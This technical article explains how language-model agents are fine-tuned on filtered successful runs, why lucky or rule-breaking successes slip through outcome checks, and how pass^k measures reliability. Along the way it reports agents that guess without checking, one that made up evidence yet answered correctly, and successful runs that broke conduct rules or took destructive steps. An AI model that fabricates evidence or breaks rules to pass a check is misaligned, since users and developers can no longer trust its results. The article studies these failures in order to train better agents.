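# Selecting repeatable rather than lucky successes when fine-tuning AI agents without reinforcement learning

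## How are agents trained on successful runs without reinforcement learning?

A language-model agent is a large language model that uses tools to run code, search the web, edit files or click through an application, reading the result of each step before choosing the next. Developers often improve such agents by having a model attempt many tasks, keeping the attempts that pass a check, and training a model to reproduce them. This requires no human demonstrations and no reinforcement learning (RL), a family of methods in which a model acts and a reward makes its actions more or less likely in future. However, it relies on the check to select attempts worth imitating, and some attempts pass by luck.

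Suppose a user gives an agent a file of shop orders and asks which region had the highest average order value in March. The agent can run Python code. A successful attempt might go like this:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The column names are unknown, so look at the file first. | Print the first five rows. | Columns: order_id, region, date, amount |
| 2 | Keep the March rows and average the amounts by region. | Filter on the month, group by region, take the mean. | North 48.10, South 52.75, West 50.30 |
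| 3 | South has the highest average. | Answer: South | (none) |

The thought is free text in which the model reasons, the action is a command to a tool (or the final answer), and the observation is whatever the tool returns. This format is called ReAct and is common in agent training. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025), which covers similar data-analysis tasks, produces 11,707 examples in this format after filtering. A rollout is one run of the agent on a task, and a trajectory is the full record of that run. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so two rollouts on the same task can proceed quite differently.

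### The loss on one trajectory

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example text token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For an agent the example text is a trajectory. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *WebDancer*, a project that trained agents to research questions on the web, use a loss that in slightly simplified notation reads

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid q, x_{<i})$$

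Here $q$ is the task, $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the tokens of the trajectory, and $x_{<i}$ is everything before token $i$, including observations. $\pi_\theta(x_i \mid q, x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights $\theta$, assigns to the token that came next. The mask $m_i$ is 1 if the agent wrote token $i$ and 0 if the environment returned it. Dividing by the sum of the masks makes the loss an average over the agent's own tokens. An agent token adds nothing to the sum if the model gives it probability 1, about 0.69 at probability 0.5, and about 4.6 at 0.01. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower this average.

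In the example, the model learns to write the command that groups orders by region. The figure 52.75 is in its context, but the model isn't trained to predict it. That seems natural, since the tool will supply the number when the model is in use. Wu and colleagues mask observations to keep outside feedback from interfering with learning, and cite earlier findings that masking generally helps.

Few studies have tested the convention directly. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on 50,000 command-line trajectories, with and without the mask. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 4.5% of tasks per attempt with the mask and 4.4% without it. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 9.2% with the mask and 7.9% without it. The unmasked models were clearly better only after a later round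 of RL, and the larger one only when it had several attempts per task. For training that stops at SFT, the mask looks harmless and perhaps slightly useful.

More importantly, $m_i$ depends only on who wrote the token, so a sensible check of the column names, an abandoned dead end, and a lucky guess all get the same weight if they are in a trajectory that is kept. What the agent learns therefore depends heavily on which trajectories are selected, although some methods also set the mask to zero for chosen steps of the agent's own.

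### Sample, check, keep, train

Rejection sampling fine-tuning is the standard way to choose them:

1. Take a set of tasks, each with a check on the result: a reference answer, a test suite, or a program that inspects the final state of a file or application.
2. Sample $n$ attempts at each task, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Run the check on each attempt and throw away the failures.
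4. Fine-tune on what remains, using the loss above.
5. If wanted, sample new attempts from the newly trained model and go round again.

An outcome filter keeps or drops a trajectory based only on its final result, as in step 3. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, then $n$ attempts add $np$ trajectories to the training set on average. With four attempts, a task at $p = 0.9$ adds an average of 3.6 trajectories and a task at $p = 0.1$ adds 0.4, so easy tasks dominate the training set unless the developer rebalances it.

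Many projects add further filters. Wu and colleagues first drop attempts in the wrong format, then have another model, GPT-4o, judge whether the answer is correct, and finally screen those that pass for repetition and poor reasoning. Filtering can discard most of the data. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which builds simulated office environments, started with 77,729 raw trajectories, of which 24,732 were valid, and trained on the 17,312 (22% of the original pool) that passed a second, model-based selection. Pipelines that use RL can also include the procedure. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) places it between two RL stages and draws four attempts per query.

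The model that produces the trajectories is the teacher and the model that trains on them is the student, though one model can be both. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) separates "strong-to-weak distillation", in which a smaller model copies a more capable one, from "iterative self-evolution", in which a model trains on its own output. Distillation can show the student trajectories it would never have produced itself, while self-training can only reinforce what the model already manages some of the time. The gains from self-training can still be large. In *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024), an agent based on Llama 3 70B booked restaurant tables on a live website, and its success rate rose from 18.6% to 67.2% after one round of fine-tuning on 600 successful trajectories. In a simulated web shop, the same kind of training raised another model's success rate only from 28.6% to 31.3%.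 Putta and colleagues find this unsurprising, because that model had already trained on demonstrations from the shop.

Both steps of the recipe, filtering and imitation, come from work on reasoning without tools. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning for many questions, kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there, since otherwise it would learn nothing from that question. The final model scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. They explicitly assume that reasoning which reaches a correct answer is of better quality than reasoning which does not. The recipe got its name a year later,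 when Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled 100 solutions to each problem in a set of school mathematics problems. They dropped solutions with wrong answers or wrong arithmetic, and kept one for each distinct list of equations. Even in this early work, the number of correct solutions was a poor guide to the value of the data. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, but a 33-billion-parameter one did not improve, although it produced far more correct solutions per problem (88.7 against 53.3). Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's solutions being too alike, with only 2.78 distinct ones per problem against 5.25 for the smaller model.

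### Is this reinforcement learning after all?

There is a fair objection to the phrase "without reinforcement learning". Write $\tau$ for a trajectory and let the reward $R(\tau)$ be 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. RL tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, and the basic way of doing so, the policy gradient, moves the weights in the direction

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

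The expectation is over trajectories sampled from the model itself. For a failure, $R(\tau) = 0$ and the term vanishes. Up to scaling, this leaves the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ over the successes, which is the direction in which SFT on those successes moves the weights. The mask also follows from the algebra, because the environment's replies do not depend on $\theta$ and so contribute no gradient. Zelikman and colleagues made the basic connection between SFT and this gradient for their own method in 2022.

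The match is exact only while the trajectories come from the model in training. Once the model has moved away from its data, or if a different model supplied the data to begin with, a weaker statement holds. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg, rewrites the expected reward as an average over the model that did the sampling, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and applies the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$ to the ratio $u = \pi_\theta(\tau)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$. This gives

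$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[R(\tau)\log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right] + C$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\theta$. The derivation assumes that the student produces nothing the sampling model could not have produced. The right-hand side is the SFT objective on filtered successes, so SFT raises a floor under the expected reward. The floor touches the true value when the two models agree and can sink well below it as they part, which is one reason to go back and sample again. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by another road: without negative examples the objective is stable, but it holds the model close to whatever produced the data.

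*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the discarded failures matter in practice by comparing rejection sampling with more elaborate algorithms on mathematics problems. It calls rejection sampling "arguably the most basic RL algorithm" for language models and refers to it as RAFT. RAFT++ adds a correction for the drift between the model that sampled the data and the model in training, and limits the size of that correction. Reinforce is the plain policy gradient, and PPO and GRPO are widely used refinements of it. The figures are average accuracy in percent over three benchmarks.

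| Method | Learns from failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Training on successes alone achieves most of the improvement that RL does. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed at around the hundredth iteration as its outputs became less varied, and GRPO overtook it. However, the model was writing single answers to mathematics problems, and it drew fresh samples at every iteration. Training a student once on a fixed set of another model's trajectories is much less like RL than RAFT is.

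The objection is mathematically correct, but "without reinforcement learning" is still a useful phrase if it means training that computes no policy-gradient update and in which failed attempts contribute nothing to the loss. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not meet this definition because it trains on pairs of better and worse attempts, although it needs no new rollouts during training. In the restaurant-booking test of Putta and colleagues, a DPO stage that used both failures and successes raised the agent's success rate from 67.2% to 71.8%.

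The practical reason to avoid RL is that it is expensive and slow. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50 steps of GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter web-research agent used about $350 in search fees and took 20 to 30 minutes a step. The paper's own agent of the same size, after SFT on 33,000 filtered trajectories, scored 47.6 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research with tools. This matched the score the paper measured for WebExplorer-8B, an agent trained with RL, but WebExplorer-8B led by 31.8 to 24.2 on a Chinese-language browsing benchmark. Filtered SFT is therefore a serious method for training agents, though adding RL often still improves the results.

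### A plain outcome filter at work

*CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the filter almost unchanged. It contains 32,112 tasks for agents that operate desktop and web applications from screenshots, each with a program that inspects the application's final state and returns a score between 0 and 1. To make SFT data, Wang, Lu and colleagues sampled four attempts per task from the teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and kept only those that scored exactly 1. About half of the attempts failed this test. The remaining 3,578 trajectories became the training set, with no reweighting, and the students (two Qwen3.5 models) trained on the teacher's tokens alone.

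That round of SFT was a warm-up for RL. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues used SFT alone on trajectories that had passed the same filter. Increasing the number of environments from 10 to 80, with about 3,000 trajectories in total, improved the student modestly, and doubling the trajectories to about 6,000 improved it substantially more. Such results give developers a reason to collect many successful trajectories.

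Yet the score depends only on how an attempt ended. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their check cannot distinguish a clean edit from destructive steps that happen to restore the same final state. The shop-order file has the same weakness. An agent that forgot to select March and averaged the whole year would also have answered "South" if South led all year, and its trajectory would have gone into the training set along with the sound one. The filter also doesn't record whether a kept trajectory was the only one of four to pass or whether all four passed. It therefore doesn't show which successes the agent would achieve again if it worked the same way a second time.

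## How can a run succeed by luck, and why does imitating it mislead?

A lucky success is a run that passes its check using an approach that would usually fail if the agent repeated it or tried it on a similar task. *AgentLens* (2026) classed 10.7% of 1,136 passing coding runs as lucky. The harm from training on such runs depends on where the luck came from, how many of them get through the filter, and what the student model can learn from them.

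### Where the luck comes from

A run can succeed because conditions in the environment happened to be favorable. An agent that requests a restaurant table for eight o'clock without checking which times are free will succeed on quiet evenings, though nothing it did made the table free. Games make this kind of chance easy to control. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) built a version of Connect Four in which the opponent plays perfectly, except that one time in five it fails to block the rightmost column when it should. A player who only stacks pieces in that column wins quickly whenever the opponent fails to block.

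Luck can also come from the model's own sampling, when the model guesses and happens to be right. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, isolated this guessing by giving Qwen3-32B small artificial tables of five candidates in which one relevant field read NOT_SUPPLIED. The instructions said that a missing value meant unknown, not false, and the model could make one tool call to look it up. It usually did, but in 33 of 512 first responses it gave a definite answer that the visible evidence did not support. Those responses came from 31 prompts, and for 29 of them the model guessed under one of the two random seeds tried but not the other.

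In a separate experiment by Bronder, 21 of 64 cases that needed the missing value ended in an unsupported answer. Ten of those answers were wrong, but eleven were right by accident, so an outcome filter would have kept those eleven. The rate varies by model, since Gemma 4 made the tool call in all 512 of its first responses.

Similar cases occur in less artificial settings. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) examined PoG, an agent that answers questions by querying a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). PoG answered 39.33% of questions correctly but reached the right answer in the graph on only 35.70%, so at least 9.2% of its correct answers were not in anything it retrieved. The model may have remembered some of these from its original training rather than guessed them. *SOAR* (2026) describes a less excusable case, in which a search agent failed to find the evidence it needed, made some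 up, and still answered correctly.

Finally, the check may pass wrong work, as with the shop-order agent that averaged the whole year instead of March. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) measured a similar problem by testing successful runs against written rules of conduct. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tool tasks, 71 of 570 successful training runs broke a rule. In 26 of those, the task called for the forbidden action, so the check conflicted with the rules.

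Checks differ a lot in how often they pass runs that broke a rule. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, where the check compares the final database with the expected one, only 1 of 152 successes broke a rule in one batch of runs and 10 of 189 in another. A forbidden change to the database usually made the task fail as well. An error that passes once by coincidence is a lucky success, but a check can also accept the same wrong method every time, and repeating the run will not expose it.

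### What an outcome filter does to the mix

Suppose an agent has several ways of approaching a task. It takes path $i$ with probability $w_i$, and that path passes the check with probability $s_i$. Out of many attempts, a fraction $w_i s_i$ both take path $i$ and pass. The filter discards the failures, so path $i$ makes up this share of the training set:

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i s_i}{\sum_j w_j s_j}$$

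By Bayes' rule, a path's share of the successful runs is proportional to how often the agent samples it times how often it succeeds when sampled. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the same reweighting for a wider class of methods.

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, prove for a simplified model that a student trained with SFT for long enough chooses each path as often as it appears in the training data. Assuming each path's own success rate doesn't change, the student's overall success rate is then $\sum_i w_i' s_i$. Some support for this assumption comes from their experiments on arithmetic and mathematics problems, where RL mostly changed which reasoning patterns a model used, while the success rate within a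 pattern sometimes hardly changed. They did not show the same for SFT on agent trajectories.

Take an agent with two paths. It follows a sound method 20% of the time, which succeeds at a rate of 0.9, and guesses 80% of the time, which succeeds at a rate of 0.2. Sound successes make up $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ of all attempts and lucky guesses $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. The agent succeeds 34% of the time, and $0.16/0.34$, or about 47%, of the runs that the filter keeps are guesses. Repeating the procedure, with fresh samples from the new model each time, gives:

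| | Share of sound path | Share of guesses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 80% | 34% |
| After one round | 53% | 47% | 57% |
| After two rounds | 84% | 16% | 78% |
| After three rounds | 96% | 4% | 87% |

So the filter already favours reliable paths. One round raises the success rate by the variance of $s$ across paths divided by its mean (here $0.0784/0.34 \approx 0.23$), which can't be negative. In this model, lucky successes never make the agent worse at the tasks it trained on, but they make the improvement smaller.

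Each round multiplies the odds of the sound path against the guess by the ratio of their success rates, which is 4.5 here. Progress is slower when those rates are closer. If the guess were replaced by a sloppy shortcut that worked 60% of the time, the ratio would be only 1.5, and the sound path would need four rounds to become more common than the shortcut. Sampling more attempts per round doesn't help, since it adds guesses and sound runs in the same proportion.

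Lucky successes therefore do the most harm when there is only one round of copying, which is common, particularly when one model trains on another's output. *Marathoner* (2026), for example, fine-tunes a base model on 40,820 trajectories from a stronger teacher, Kimi K3, selected only for passing every unit test. The student copies any lucky runs among them, and no later round of sampling from the teacher reduces their share.

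A second round does not always produce the gains in the table either. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) ran two rounds of rejection sampling fine-tuning on an agent that thinks while its user is still talking. In the second round, each of the two versions of the model gained 5 or 6 points on one score and lost 2 or 2.5 on the other, with margins of error of about 6 points either way. Behaviour that the filter barely constrained also hardly changed. One of the filter's rules capped how much the agent could say before the user had finished, at 120 words. Most surviving runs were just under the cap, so the student still talked over people almost as much as before (a median of 97 words, down from 101).

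### Copying the gamblers who won

The two-path example treats every failure as equally bad. Paster and colleagues examined what happens when failures carry a penalty and the luck comes from the environment. They studied return-conditioned learning, in which a model trains on many trajectories, each labelled with the total reward it earned (the return), and then chooses actions typical of high-return trajectories. With unlimited data, asking such a model for a particular return amounts to copying the runs that earned it. Training only on runs that passed likewise copies the runs with a chosen label, so the analysis applies to outcome filters too.

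Their illustration is a game with three actions. One is safe and always pays 1. The other two are gambles, which pay −5 and −2.5 on average, and the milder of them pays 1 about half the time. The training data come from a player who picks each action a third of the time. Now copy every run that earned 1. The safe action contributes all of its runs and the milder gamble contributes half of its own, so two thirds of the copied runs are safe and one third are winning gambles. A student with these habits earns

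$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

on average. That is better than the random player, who averages about −2.2, but the student could have had 1 every time. No amount of extra data changes the result, because the losing gambles never enter the training set.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme case. One action always earns a reward of 10, and another earns 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. A learner that copies the highest return in the data chooses the second action every time and averages 1. For a tool-using agent, the comparable danger is a step that is usually harmless but occasionally does serious damage, such as overwriting a file without a backup. The runs in which it went wrong fail the check and are discarded, so the training data contains no record of the damage.

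Paster and colleagues then ask when copying does work. They call a goal consistently achievable if a policy trained to reach it always does. Write $s_t$ for the state of the environment at step $t$, $a_t$ for the agent's action, and $I(\tau)=z$ for the statement that trajectory $\tau$ reached goal $z$. Their theorem states that, for a policy trained by copying, a goal found in the data is consistently achievable if and only if

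$$p(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\, I(\tau)=z)$$

The left side describes how the environment responds across all the data, and the right side how it responds in the runs that reached the goal. The two must match because the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the student's choices and the environment's responses. The student copies its choices from the successful runs. If the environment also responds as it did in those runs, the student's trajectories follow the same distribution as the successful ones, and all of them reach the goal. In the gambling game the match fails. The milder gamble pays 1 about half the time in the full data but every time in the selected data, so no player could have produced the selected runs on purpose.

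Yang and colleagues showed with a small counterexample that the first version of this theorem was wrong. In their example, an agent makes two successive choices, each 0 or 1, in an environment with no randomness. The runs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are grouped together, and a policy that uses only the current state is trained to imitate them. At each step that policy picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, so half of its runs are (0, 1) or (1, 0), which were not in the group. The corrected theorem requires a policy that uses the whole history. Language-model agents usually have their full trajectory in context, so this condition suits them better than it suits many of the systems the theorem was written for.

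The remedy that Paster and colleagues propose, called ESPER, is to stop judging a run by its own return. It has three stages:

1. A network sorts trajectories into clusters. Training rewards it for clusters that help predict the agent's actions, and penalises it for clusters that help a second network predict how the environment will respond. The clusters should then record what the agent did and leave out how lucky it was.
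2. A model estimates the average return in each cluster, and every trajectory gets that average as its label.
3. The policy trains on the new labels.

In the gambling game, a good clustering puts all runs with the same action together. The milder gamble gets the label −2.5 whether it won or lost, and only the safe action gets the label 1. The table shows each method's best average return, out of a maximum of 1.0 in every game. CQL is an established RL method that learns the value of actions from stored data, and 2048 is a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random.

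| Game | Copying by return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The 0.80 for Connect Four looks doubtful, because the same baseline never gets above 0.2 elsewhere in the paper and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. ESPER scores higher whichever figure is used. In 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million steps did not improve copying by return, while ESPER's results came closer to its targets.

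Averaging also has drawbacks. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment responds, and its clustering can vary between training runs. Yang and colleagues add that two quite different behaviours may have the same average return, so the policy can end up blending them. Their alternative conditions the policy on a learned summary of each trajectory, constrained to exclude information about the environment's random responses. When the environment is random, *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) estimates the target return from the whole dataset rather than from single runs. All three methods judge a way of acting by more than one outcome, which an agent developer can do more directly by running the task again.

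### What if the tools are deterministic?

A good objection is that the tools agents use are mostly deterministic. Python returns the same average each time it reads the same file, and a test suite in a fresh container normally returns the same verdict on the same code. In such an environment, repeating a successful run's actions will produce another success. Paster and colleagues accept this point, and on nine datasets from simulated robots with deterministic physics, ESPER had no consistent advantage over copying by return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that copying by return finds the best policy in a fully deterministic environment, provided that the data are unlimited and include the best achievable return, and that the learner is conditioned on that return.

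The guarantee weakens quickly once the environment is only nearly deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the gap between the return a learner asks for and the return it gets by

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest chance that the environment departs from its normal response at any step, $\alpha$ is the share of runs in the data that achieve the requested return, and $H$ is the number of steps. A small $\epsilon$ is not much comfort if successes are rare or tasks are long. One of their examples, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, has a good action that succeeds 99% of the time but that the data-collecting agent takes only 1% of the time, and a bad action with those two numbers swapped. By the share rule each supplies half of the successes. The student then succeeds half the time in an environment that almost never surprises anyone.

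Still, many tool environments are deterministic enough that the reply covers most of the luck they could introduce. It doesn't cover guesses or faulty checks, because agents are trained to handle tasks outside their training set. The agent that forgot to select March will correctly answer "South" every time it runs on that file. But a student trained on that trajectory learns to answer a question about March by averaging all the rows. On a file where the leading region changes from month to month, it will give a wrong answer, and rerunning the original task could not have revealed the mistake.

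Bronder's tables show the mechanism for guesses especially clearly, because each visible prompt came with two possible hidden values. The model's unsupported answer was correct under one value and wrong under the other, and the model could not tell from the prompt which one applied. If a developer collected runs on these tables and kept those with correct answers, the filter would keep a run that skipped the tool call exactly when the missing value happened to make the guess correct. A student trained on these runs would repeatedly see an agent treat "unknown" as "no" and answer correctly. The tool is deterministic, but which task comes next is random, so a hidden value that the agent never looked up is as unpredictable to it as a dice roll. The condition in the theorem of Paster and colleagues therefore fails in the same way as in the gambling game, since the selected runs misrepresent how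 often the guess is correct.

SFT teaches the student to predict each action from the text before it. When the teacher's action followed from something in that text, such as a column name it had just printed, the student can learn the connection and use it elsewhere. When the teacher guessed, there is no connection to learn, so the student can either memorise that particular answer, which is useless on a new task, or learn the habit of committing to an answer at that point without checking. The student can carry that habit into new tasks, where an unchecked guess may well be wrong.

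*GeoDisaster* (2026), which trains a team of cooperating agents to analyse disaster imagery, notes that a run can succeed even though one agent broke its instructions, because another agent compensated. The paper argues that copying such runs teaches agents to tolerate violations, which hurts performance when conditions change. Its training data therefore replace each erroneous action with a corrected one. The argument is plausible, but a repaired error differs from a lucky guess because recovering from a mistake is a useful skill. A trajectory that contains both the mistake and the recovery may teach some of each.

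### The failures a student never sees

A flawed action that sometimes leads to success will usually lead to failure more often, and SFT on successes leaves those failures out. In *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain why this could matter, although their subject is RL. They argue that the penalties RL gives bad steps in failed trajectories should outweigh the rewards it gives the same steps in successful ones. This responds to many researchers' worry that RL rewards every step of a successful trajectory, including the bad ones.

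The argument runs as follows. GRPO scores each attempt by its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward for attempts at the same task (divided by a scaling factor, which can be ignored here). If the agent takes a flawed action with probability $q$, and the action adds $r$ to the chance of failure, then its expected contribution is

$$A = -r\,q\,(1-q)$$

This is negative unless the action is harmless or the agent always takes it. For the guess in the two-path example, $q = 0.8$ and $r = 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, so $A = -0.112$. The average reward is 0.34, so successful guesses, which are 16% of attempts, score $+0.66$ each, and failed guesses, which are 64% of attempts, score $-0.34$ each. Weighted by frequency, the successes contribute $+0.106$ and the failures $-0.218$, which add up to $-0.112$.

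Training on successes alone gives the student only the 16%. SFT can still suppress the guess at first, as RL does. Probabilities must add up to one, so making the sound path more likely takes probability away from the guess. If the student is the same model that produced the data and can choose freely between the two paths, the first update again gives the guess a push of $-0.112$, up to scaling. But SFT on a fixed dataset stops lowering the guess's probability at 47%, the guess's share of the data. At that point, RL with fresh attempts would still have an expected advantage of about $-0.17$ for the guess and would keep making it less likely. The argument of Liu and colleagues therefore applies only to the start of SFT.

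It also requires at least one sound run among those that pass the filter. Suppose the developer samples four attempts at each task from the agent in the example. In about 32% of the tasks that contribute anything to the training set, every run that passes the filter is a guess. The data for those tasks contains no evidence for another approach, and the filter has removed the failed attempts that would have shown the guess to be unreliable.

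Learning from failed runs as well as successful ones does not always prevent this. Liu and colleagues' main finding is that RL sometimes strengthens flawed actions even though it penalizes them on average. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, pointless repeated actions appeared more often in failed runs than in successful ones, yet the model became more likely to take some of them as training went on. Liu and colleagues attribute this to "gradient coupling". An agent's successive steps look very alike, so an update that makes a good action more likely in one context also makes similar actions more likely in similar contexts, including bad ones. The penalty $r\,q\,(1-q)$ is largest at $q = 0.5$ and shrinks above it, so it can be too weak to correct a flawed action that the agent already takes more than half the time. Liu and colleagues call this region the "danger zone".

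This problem probably also occurs in SFT, in a worse form. Agent tasks contain similar contexts whether or not RL is used, so copying a guess in one context should encourage guessing in similar ones, and SFT applies no penalty to offset this. The problem also matters when SFT is used as a warm-up for RL, which is common. Liu and colleagues recommend such a warm-up because it can make flawed actions rare before RL begins, but in the two-path example, one round of filtered SFT leaves the guess at 47%, only just outside the danger zone.

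If SFT misleads because it discards failures, restoring some information about them should help. Liu and colleagues trained a model to classify actions as good or bad alongside its normal RL training. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, success on ALFWorld rose from 69.7% to 81.5% on unfamiliar task categories, but only from 86.7% to 89.8% on familiar ones. We would expect a larger gain on unfamiliar tasks if the model had learned to tell good actions from bad. But the baseline had already trained on failures through RL, so the experiment does not isolate what SFT loses by discarding them.

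In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) test the idea within SFT, on mathematics problems without tools. They argue that a model trained only on correct solutions becomes overconfident because it never sees how correct reasoning differs from incorrect reasoning. Their method trains the model on correct solutions and also trains it to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a solution is right, with failed attempts as the "no" examples. They measure calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

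The results only partly support the diagnosis. Of six models, only Qwen-3-4B became clearly more overconfident after ordinary training on successes. Its calibration error rose from 0.093 to 0.273, while the error in the other five rose or fell by at most 0.023. The evidence for the remedy seems stronger. Compared with training on successes alone, adding the failures reduced calibration error in all four models with at least 3 billion parameters (from 0.382 to 0.108 in one case) and slightly raised accuracy. It made calibration worse in the two smallest models.

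In the airline tasks in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, nearly all successful runs obeyed the rules, so checking them for violations removed almost nothing. Most violations were in failed runs, which a method that trains only on successes cannot use.

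## How many repeated attempts does it take to tell luck from a sound method?

When a sound method succeeds far more often than a guess, three or four successful attempts are usually enough to tell them apart. The number needed rises steeply as the two success rates get closer. Every attempt also has to use the same method, which doesn't happen when a developer simply runs the task again.

### Three ways to count successes

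Suppose an agent attempts one task repeatedly, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$. This $p$ is the agent's pass rate on the task. Two related measures describe a group of $k$ attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. In the two-path example, where the agent succeeds 34% of the time, pass@4 is 81% and pass^4 is 1.3%. Pass@k suits programming tasks, where tests can pick out a working solution from many candidates. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to succeed every time.

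Nobody knows $p$ in advance, so researchers run the task $n$ times, count the $c$ successes, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k \approx \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. With two successes in four runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 1/6, because only one of the six pairs contains both successes. The shortcut $(c/n)^k$, where $c$ is the number of successes in $n$ runs, would give 1/4. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this shortcut is too high on average because it lets one successful run count several times in the same group. The error is large when there are few runs. If each run has a 34% chance of success and there are three runs, the true pass^3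 is 3.9%, but the shortcut averages 12%.

A benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its tasks, which can hide large differences between them. On Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

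### How consistent are current agents?

Li, Ko and colleagues (*One Success Isn't Reliability*, 2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. The table groups the tasks by how many of the 20 attempts succeeded.

| Model | Pass rate | Tasks with no success | Tasks with some successes | Tasks with 20 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
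| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 54 | 415 | 38 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have nearly the same pass rate, but GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks on every attempt and Kimi K3 only 68. This matters for training because developers use Kimi K3 as a teacher, for example in *Marathoner*. An outcome filter would keep all of Kimi K3's successful runs, even though about 77% of those in this test came from tasks that it also failed at least once, compared with about 29% for Claude Opus 5.

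Most of the successes that were not repeated in all 20 attempts were not necessarily lucky. Requiring 20 out of 20 is very strict, because a method that works 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Some of the failures also weren't the agents' fault, since Li, Ko and colleagues counted system errors as failures, and the simulated customers sometimes made things up.

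Frontier models can also be much more consistent than this. On the 467 tasks of *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long chains of dependent software calls, frontier models' pass^5 was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below their pass rate, while the smaller gpt-5.4-mini's was 26.3 points below. Pass@5 was between 85% and 92% for every model, so a developer who kept any success from five attempts would barely notice the difference between the models.

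### Repeating the same path

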